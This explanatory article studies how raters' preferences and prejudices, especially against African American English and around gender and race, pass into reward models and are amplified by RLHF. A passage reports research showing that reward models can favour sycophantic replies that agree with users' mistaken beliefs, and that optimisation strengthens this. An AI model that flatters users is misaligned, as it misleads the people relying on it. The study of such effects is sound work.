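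### From a choice to a score

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. By ranking nine, one person could supply 36 pairwise comparisons, all reflecting their own taste. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison. When it checked, its contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

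The reward model's score for an answer is called its reward, r. To link rewards to choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make its loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. For each comparison,

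loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

The loss is about 0.1 if the reward model gives the rater's choice a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if it gives that choice a 10% chance.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers that are equally accurate, helpful and long. One answer in each pair is in Standard American English and the other is in African American English, and the raters choose the standard one 60% of the time. The training loss is smallest when the reward model predicts that 60% rate, which requires it to score the standard answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap would be the same whether the raters disliked speakers of African American English or had some other reason for their choices.

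### From a score to an answer

If developers trained the language model for high scores alone, it could drift into odd text that happens to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers that the model now gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer y the probability

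π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the answer's starting probability and Z makes all the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same formula to train a model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a whole family of methods that grew out of this one. Skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem, because the best possible model is the same.

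With only two answers, the formula becomes

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the model was at first equally likely to answer in either dialect. With β = 1, the 0.41 gap multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the model uses Standard American English 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With β = 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model uses Standard American English about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, where a mild preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model.

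This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the choices perfectly, that the answers differ only in dialect, and that training reaches the best possible model. Real training may stop well short of that, so a finished chatbot may be much less extreme than the 98:2 split towards which training pushes it. The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

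### Pooling many raters

Raters do not all have the same preferences. Suppose 30% of them choose the standard dialect 90% of the time and the other 70% are indifferent. Together, they choose the standard dialect 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62% of the time. At β = 0.1, that 62:38 preference leads the model to split its answers about 99:1 in favour of the standard dialect, even though most raters had no preference.

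Opposite prejudices can cancel out. If 20% of raters favour the standard dialect 90:10, another 20% favour African American English (AAE) just as strongly and the rest are indifferent, the pooled choice is 50:50 and the reward gap is zero. If 30% favour the standard dialect and 20% favour AAE, the pooled choice is 54:46 in favour of the standard dialect. Prejudices that many raters share remain after averaging, and optimisation can then enlarge them. The table shows how often the model that does best on the training objective would use the standard dialect if it started out using both dialects equally often.

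| Raters' pooled choice | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 54:46 | 54% | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 62:38 | 62% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

OpenAI found evidence that reward models learn mostly shared tastes. It divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that individual quirks had little effect, but it doesn't rule out a prejudice common to all five groups, because learning such a prejudice would make a model better at predicting the choices of the group left out.

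Averaging also discards information about how much an answer matters to each rater. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off users. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

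Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but users vote 80:20 against it. If the model starts out mentioning the grant half the time, then at β = 0.1 the best possible model would mention it about once in a million answers. No one in this example is prejudiced against poor students. The majority's slight preference prevails because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly.

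Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The majority's favourite wins when there are only two answers, but may not when there are more. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, and A wins 60% of its comparisons. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the higher reward. The result can also depend on which answers developers include in the comparisons, and raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence it.

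Pooling is sometimes harmless. If raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, the reward model generally ranks answers by average satisfaction. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this ranking from pooled comparisons alone. They see some benefit in giving less weight to strong feelings, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a rater who detests a group gets no more votes than one who mildly dislikes it.

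Later papers have examined the disadvantage to minorities more closely. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a group's influence depends on how often its preferences appear in the data, so a small group can lose consistently even if its members all agree. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average satisfaction that RLHF delivers with the best achievable when users differ. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average to RLHF's can have no upper limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare. This worst-case result does not estimate how far real chatbots fall short.

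### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51:49 preference would be enough to cause this, because the model would get the most reward by always giving the slightly more popular answer. The usual penalty prevents this but makes the result depend on the starting model, which has its own biases. The paper shows that the problem remains even if the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly.

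Suppose pretraining left the model using the standard dialect 99% of the time, and raters prefer AAE 60:40. At β = 1, the model's use of the standard dialect would fall only to 98.5%, but at β = 0.1 it would fall to 63%. Lowering β therefore gives the raters' prejudices more influence relative to those in the pretraining text. If the raters had no preference, the figure would stay at 99% at any β.

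In experiments with Meta's small language models OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two answers. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a long answer involves many word choices, which makes any exact wording improbable. This makes the finding weaker evidence about viewpoints, since a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways and may still express a minority view even if one particular wording of it has almost no chance of appearing.

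Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, so that a 60:40 preference produces answers in the same ratio. The plain version made OPT-1.3B write badly, so they applied it only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between each model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Stopping training early is simpler and also reduces the bias, but it leaves the target of training unchanged. Neither remedy removes prejudice, because a model that copied the raters' 60:40 preference would still disfavour AAE.

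Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, because a single number, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model. They propose setting the two separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second explanation better, since removing the penalty makes the result more extreme.

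When a model's outputs lose variety, it can keep giving a character the same gender even if the prompt does not mention gender. Slocum and colleagues trained a version of the language model Mistral-7B on a public preference dataset and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories tended to give the doctor the same name and gender. The experiment does not show whether that tendency came from the raters or from the starting model.

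Some sharpening, where a model favours the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did, is useful. If raters all prefer the correct answer but click on the wrong one 20% of the time, the model should still give the correct answer almost every time. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is one reason quality fell when they tried to preserve too much variety. But the formula treats an 80:20 split the same whether the 20% are slips, reasonable minority tastes or the only unprejudiced votes.

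Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested amplification more directly in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They collected questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

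Optimisation therefore strengthened whichever leaning the reward model already had. The theorem applies to any trait of an answer, including its dialect, although Shapira and colleagues tested only sycophancy. It also implies that optimisation has little to amplify if the starting model almost never produces the trait.

### Prejudice, instructions and habits

Raters can pass on the preferences of the researchers who instruct them as well as their own prejudices. InstructGPT sometimes hedged, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. Contractors could have followed that instruction even if they disliked hedging. The researchers acknowledged that they were training the model towards their own preferences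 as well as the contractors'.

Work by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that the instructions given to raters can have a large effect on a reward model. They trained one model on comparisons in which raters had to pick the more helpful answer, and another on comparisons in which raters had to pick the less harmful one. Both models then scored answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The first model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and the second did so for 3.7%. The raters had judged different conversations in the two sets, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

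Raters also have habits, such as favouring long or formal answers, that may not reflect any opinion about a group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that someone whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's gets a model that suits them badly in all three. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking for the effects of a rater's temporary state.

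In the strict sense, a model inherits raters' prejudice only if their attitudes towards a group affected the choices it learned from. If raters mark down African American English (AAE) because a company told them to penalise "unprofessional" language, the bias comes from the instruction. If they mark it down because they prefer formal prose, the bias is a side effect of their taste. AAE speakers may be treated equally badly in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Hiring less prejudiced raters would not help if they received the same instruction.

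The causes can be hard to separate, because a person's idea of what sounds formal or professional may reflect prejudice. One check is to have raters compare a casual answer in AAE with an equally casual one in Standard American English. If they still choose the standard version, a preference for formality cannot explain the choice.

### Answers that no rater read

OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The final stage of training used another 31,000 prompts without any human ratings. The reward model scored the new answers using features associated with high or low rankings in its training data. If raters marked down African American English in answers about schoolwork, the reward model may also give it lower scores in answers about cooking, spreading the prejudice to subjects where no rater had shown it.

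Reward models can even react to kinds of text that would not normally appear in the preference data companies collect from raters. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put phrases such as "I am a woman" in front of otherwise identical answers and found that the scores changed.

A reward model can also learn a prejudice that no rater had. Suppose raters see 100 pairs, each with one answer in Standard American English and one in AAE. In 30 pairs, only the AAE answer contains a factual mistake; in 10, only the standard one does; and in 60, neither does. The raters ignore dialect, always reject the mistaken answer and otherwise split evenly, so the standard answer wins 30 + 30 = 60 times. A reward model that can recognise the dialect but not the mistakes would learn the same 0.41 gap as before, because dialect has become a proxy for error, much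 as a netball club became a proxy for gender in the hiring example.

A reward model's bias may also come from the language model on which it is built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. More generally, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships.

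Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The difference between the models based on Llama and Gemma narrowed as the researchers added comparisons, and most of it was gone after roughly 100,000. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. The experiments show that a reward model can have leanings that did not come from its raters, so researchers need evidence from the ratings themselves before they blame raters for a biased model. The experiments did not measure racial or gender prejudice.

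## Whether raters' backgrounds and beliefs change their ratings

Companies have published little about the people who rate their models' responses. The most detailed figures come from a 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which includes an anonymous survey that 19 of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors answered. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

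OpenAI had screened these contractors with a test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, favouring applicants who agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time or more. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying. A second set of contractors, who had not taken the test, also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. This suggests that the screening did not produce this preference, although both sets came from the same vendors.

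*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a survey of the people who provided Anthropic's early preference data. A regular group of about 30 did the high-priority work, and a larger group mostly tried to get the model to say harmful things. *LaMDA* (2022) gives figures for the Americans who judged whether the answers from Google's chatbot were safe.

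| Raters | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (19 people) | 32% | 11% |
| Anthropic, regular group (28 people) | 68% | 4% |
| Anthropic, larger group (115 people) | 82% | 9% |
| Google, LaMDA safety raters | 41% | 27% |

With groups this small, 11% is two people and 4% is one. Some members of a group can also produce much more of its data than others. About half of Anthropic's regular raters, some 15 people, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and they usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys covered traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not political views or attitudes to race.

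A company's raters can change quickly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI described an earlier group as more likely to be white and American. Old figures are therefore a poor guide to who rates today's chatbots. Yet in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) still describe OpenAI's raters as mostly Filipino and Bangladeshi, which seems to be based on those 19 people. They also point out that users cannot know who the raters are.

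The Guardian found in 2025 that thousands of contract workers, many of them in the United States, were rating answers for Google's Gemini. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that most public evidence about the strain of such work concerns people who label harmful content, with much less about people who rank chatbot answers.

### African American English and the label "offensive"

The clearest case of software inheriting a bias from its raters predates the widespread use of RLHF and involves programs that detect abusive posts on social media, which learn from posts labelled by paid workers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, containing about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English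 (AAE). The more likely a tweet was to be in AAE, the more often workers had labelled it "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English (AAE) and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Among tweets that workers had not labelled "abusive", the second classifier wrongly applied that label to 26.0% of those in AAE and 4.5% of those in English more typical of white users.

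Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of the others. It could be this accurate on AAE tweets while wrongly flagging so many of the inoffensive ones only because workers had labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets offensive, which left few that it could wrongly flag.

The bias also carried over to new tweets. In one collection, the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. In another, where users had stated their race, the first classifier labelled tweets by African Americans offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users.

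These figures do not prove that the workers were wrong. The creators of the first collection found tweets by searching for terms on a hate-speech list. Some of those terms are slurs that Black speakers use among themselves without hostility, but the AAE tweets found this way may also have been unusually rude. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that they had not tested this.

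An experiment gives better evidence, because it kept the tweets the same and changed only what raters knew. The researchers collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers for each condition. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" about tweets in AAE.

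| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Some of the original labels therefore depended on raters not knowing, or not thinking about, how the author spoke. The researchers note that part of the effect may come from raters avoiding answers that make them look prejudiced, since they had just read a reminder about race. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how much fairer the software would have become.

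The study shows bias passing from labels to software, but that bias may not have started as prejudice. A rater unfamiliar with reclaimed slurs can mistake a friendly greeting for an insult without any ill will towards the writer.

### Measuring raters' attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were in AAE, and five contained swearing but neither of the other features. The raters then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including items from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire that measures resentment towards racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

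Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Conservatives and people who strongly valued the freedom to say offensive things also gave these posts lower ratings, while people who believed that hate speech does harm gave them higher ones.

People with more racist beliefs were only slightly more likely to call posts in AAE racist (0.09), and not significantly more likely to call them offensive. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. Belief in a single correct form of English did not predict the ratings either, although it did predict stronger objections to swearing.

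In a second study, 173 people rated 571 real posts, many of which contained swearing or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings just missed statistical significance. The abstract's statement that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic is accurate about the direction of the effect, but gives little idea of how small and inconsistent it was.

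The two papers give strong evidence that raters with racist beliefs are less likely to object to prejudice against Black people. The evidence is also strong that raters misjudge AAE when they lack context, which may be true of raters with quite different politics. So the papers don't establish that racist raters make software biased against Black speech. Neither paper tested a chatbot, but if both patterns carried over to chatbot training, raters with racist beliefs would make the model more tolerant of racist answers, and raters unfamiliar with AAE would make it penalise harmless speech.

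Sap and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores how toxic a text is. On anti-Black posts, the tool's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of raters who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of raters who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers called this comparison a pilot. The result also cannot show that people with racist beliefs supplied the tool's training labels, because software that looks mainly for rude words would also miss politely worded racism.

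### Small differences between people, large differences between groups

Two later datasets deal with chatbots. Google researchers built DICES in 2023 to study how people of different backgrounds judge the safety of a chatbot's conversations. In one part, more than 100 Americans judged each of 350 conversations. Christopher Homan and colleagues found that race and gender affected the ratings in combination.

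PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, recorded how 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers in their own conversations with 21 language models. Some models moved several places in the ranking when the researchers counted only people from one region. Participants chose what to talk about, and different groups tended to raise different subjects, so a difference in scores does not always mean that two groups would judge the same answer differently. DICES avoids this problem because everyone rated the same conversations.

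Yet knowing a rater's race or gender says little about how that person will rate. The figures in *Annotators with Attitudes* make it possible to estimate how little. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a trait accounts for. For ratings of how offensive the anti-Black posts were, the shares are roughly:

| Trait | Share of the variation between raters |
|---|---|
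| Racist beliefs | 26% |
| Political leaning | 14% |
| Gender | 2.5% |
| Race (Black or white) | 1% |

The shares overlap and cannot be added together, because raters' beliefs are correlated with their politics. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive on average than white raters did (3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale), but people of the same race differed from each other by far more than that. A company that chose its raters by race alone would therefore have little control over the attitudes that affect ratings more than race does.

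A trait can explain little of the variation in raters' individual ratings and still determine how a panel labels an answer. Suppose people rate how harmful an answer is from 0 to 100, and call it harmful if they rate it above 50. Ratings follow a bell curve centred on 45 in group A and 55 in group B, with a standard deviation of 25 in both. If the groups are the same size, membership explains under 4% of the variation in ratings, and a random person from B will rate the answer higher than a random person from A only 61% of the time. But 58% of B and 42% of A call the answer harmful, so the majority of a large panel will almost always call it harmful if the panel is drawn from B and harmless if it is drawn from A.

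A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so it resembles a large panel of raters more than a single rater. Rater demographics could therefore have a real effect on a model even where studies find only weak effects on individual raters. Those studies do rule out the simpler explanation that each rater's demographic group determines their ratings.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

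All this assumes that a rating records something the rater thinks. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings often don't. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind.

A person's ratings of two nearly identical items were counted as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful various requests are. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another that asked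 for much the same thing in different words.

The paper's most striking result uses a different measure. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size from all that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out raters with high ratios changed the result for 18.6% of requests.

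This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded raters were worse. Suppose a theme contains three harmless questions about privacy and three requests for help with stalking. Someone who rates all six 90 has a ratio of zero, while someone who rates the harmless questions 10 and the dangerous requests 90 has a high ratio, even though the second person has read more carefully. Judging by topic alone would also explain why raters with low ratios were stricter. Some labels also seem to have been borderline. In an appendix, 17 requests changed label when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when panels came only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

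They also found that race, gender, politics and other traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so a company could not solve that problem by excluding raters from some demographic group. This finding is about how much a person's scores vary, not whether groups lean in different directions, so it does not conflict with the DICES results.

Random answers weaken the prejudice that a model learns from raters. Suppose raters who think about their choice prefer Standard American English to AAE 60:40, but half of all choices are random clicks. The recorded preference is then 55:45, and the gap in reward falls from 0.41 to 0.20. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the best possible model would use the standard dialect about 88% of the time instead of 98%. This is still well above the 55% recorded in the ratings, so training can enlarge a preference even after random answers have weakened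 it.

Answers that raters make up on the spot are more worrying, because the cues that shape them can push many raters the same way. A rater with no firm view of two similar responses may prefer the one that sounds more educated, and dialect could influence that impression. The 2019 experiment fits this explanation, because a line or two about dialect or race changed the ratings of the same tweets. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test racial cues, so the link is a hypothesis. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests, also without data of its own, that stressful conditions shared by many raters could shift their judgements in the same direction, and that collecting more ratings under those conditions would not remove the error.

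If raters do make up their answers in this way, a model could learn a bias against a dialect from people who have no settled opinion about its speakers. Unstable ratings therefore weaken the claim that a model has absorbed its raters' considered prejudices more than the claim that its bias came from the ratings. Researchers could test the ratings for such a bias by showing the same raters pairs of answers that differ only in dialect, and repeating some pairs later with the two answers swapped. Random clicking would favour neither dialect, while a shared leaning would produce a consistent majority for one of them, even if individual raters often changed their minds.

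## Tests of reward models for racial and gender bias

Companies seldom let outsiders examine their preference data or reward models, but universities and AI firms have published many reward models that anyone can download. These models are easy to test with matched pairs, because a reward model will score any answer or picture.

### Answers in African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 published reward models on dialect. It started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, each with a better and a worse answer. People had judged some of the pairs, and in others the answer from a stronger language model was assumed to be better. Software then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English (AAE). Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is" in some places, and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

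All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

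A penalty on AAE would not explain this result, because both answers were in AAE and the penalty would cancel out. The failure looks more like that of speech recognition software, which makes more mistakes on a dialect that is rare in its training data. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in a range of preference datasets.

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models penalize African American English (AAE) by comparing their scores for the same answer in AAE and in Standard American English. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This held even when the prompt was in AAE, so training with these models would push a chatbot to reply in Standard American English to someone who writes in AAE. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one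 that used the standard dialect.

The weakness of these tests is that they used software-generated AAE. Students who spoke the dialect had rated text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One rewritten answer included a request that the user "uploat" some test results. A reward model that penalizes spelling mistakes would give such an answer a lower score whether or not it was biased against the dialect, and odd spelling could also explain some of the lost accuracy.

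The results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in AAE with translations into standard English. Six reward models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. A second analysis used software to estimate how strongly each text resembled AAE, and nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that resembled it more. Tweets are unlike chatbot answers, and these had no prompts, so this test is not decisive either. A better test would use answers written by AAE speakers, with misspelled answers in standard English as a control.

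### "I am a woman"

Kumar and colleagues used explicit statements of identity instead of dialect. They trained reward models on public datasets, then had each one compare two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". Their main measure was

win rate = answers for which the first copy scores higher / all answers tested.

A reward model that ignores the statements should have a win rate of about 50%.

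Most of the datasets came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as the better answer. A reward model built on Meta's Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal-advice forum scored the "woman" copy above the "man" copy for about 90% of answers, and "I am black" above "I am white" for 79%. The preference for "woman" appeared in all four forums the researchers tried, but the racial pattern was less consistent.

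The results differed for reward models trained on Anthropic's data, in which language models had written the answers. A copy with no statement usually scored higher than one with a statement about gender, and copies with "woman" did at least as well as copies with "man". The racial results were noisy, but copies with "white" tended to score higher than copies with "black".

A win rate can make a tiny difference look large, because a copy that always scores slightly higher has a win rate of 100%. Kumar and colleagues therefore also attached the statements to answers of different quality, and found that the statements could outweigh an answer's content. The legal-advice reward model normally agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman". On a forum about human resources, the same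 change reduced accuracy to 47%, which is worse than chance.

This is hard to call prejudice, since no voter or rater had judged answers with these statements added. On a legal-advice forum, people who mention who they are may be writing from experience, and other users may reward that. The reward model would then learn that a personal statement is a sign of a good comment. This could explain why "I am a woman" beat no statement for 99% of answers, but not why it beat "I am a man". Kumar and colleagues did not report how often such phrases occur in popular comments, which would help settle this. In Anthropic's data, a chatbot's claim to have a race or gender is false, so penalizing all such claims would make sense, but penalizing "black" more than "white" would not.

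The direct effect on a chatbot may be small because chatbots rarely begin an answer this way, so training would have little to amplify. The researchers warn that a reward model could also pick up a person's identity from a user profile or from earlier in a conversation, but they did not test this.

The researchers also tested a fix. For each training example, they added three copies with randomly chosen identity statements in front of the two answers and kept the original verdict, so the statements no longer helped to predict which answer was better. In reward models built on Llama 2 7B, win rates between "woman" and "man" moved close to 50%, and the statements reduced accuracy much less. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. Training with racial statements also reduced the effect of gender statements, though by less. The fix may not work for signs of identity that developers did not think to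 include, such as dialect.

### Whose choices and opinions reward models match

A reward model can also be biased in that it predicts some people's preferences better than others'. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, checked how often nine reward models agreed with the people who scored chatbot answers for PRISM. For each trait, they calculated the gap in agreement between the group a model agreed with most and the group it agreed with least.

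| Trait | Gap in agreement, in percentage points | Reward models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |

The gaps for different traits are not directly comparable. There are ten religions, some represented by few people, so the gap between the highest and lowest group will be larger by chance than it is for gender. PRISM's participants also chose their own topics, so a reward model could agree less with a group because its members asked harder questions. Still, the differences by ethnicity were significant for every reward model, while the differences by gender were significant for fewer than half.

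In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered controversial questions from the perspectives of different racial and gender groups, and the researchers scored its answers with the reward model. Answers from a white perspective averaged −5.47, compared with −5.79 for a Black perspective and −5.88 for an Asian one. Female perspectives scored slightly higher than male ones (−5.47 and −5.57), and non-binary perspectives scored lowest, at −6.02. These figures depend as much on GPT-4o's impressions of each group as on the reward model, because GPT-4o may have written worse answers for some groups.

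Li and colleagues then retrained two reward models to give such answers more equal scores. The new objective was to minimise

(1 − λ) × average squared gap between the groups' scores + λ × squared change in the model's parameters,

where λ sets how strongly the retrained model must resemble the original. For a model based on Llama 3.2, the gap in agreement, averaged over nine traits, fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.6% to 81.8%. The formula shows why there is a cost: with λ at zero, a reward model could reach the minimum by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless.

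In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. The percentages most closely matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education.

The reward models largely matched the same income groups and political parties best, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.83. The correlation for ethnic groups was only 0.30, so there was little sign that the models tended to reflect the opinions of the same ethnic group. A reward model could also match a group closely without favoring the group's opinions. If it gave four options nearly equal scores, each would get about 25%, and the model would appear to match whichever group was most divided.

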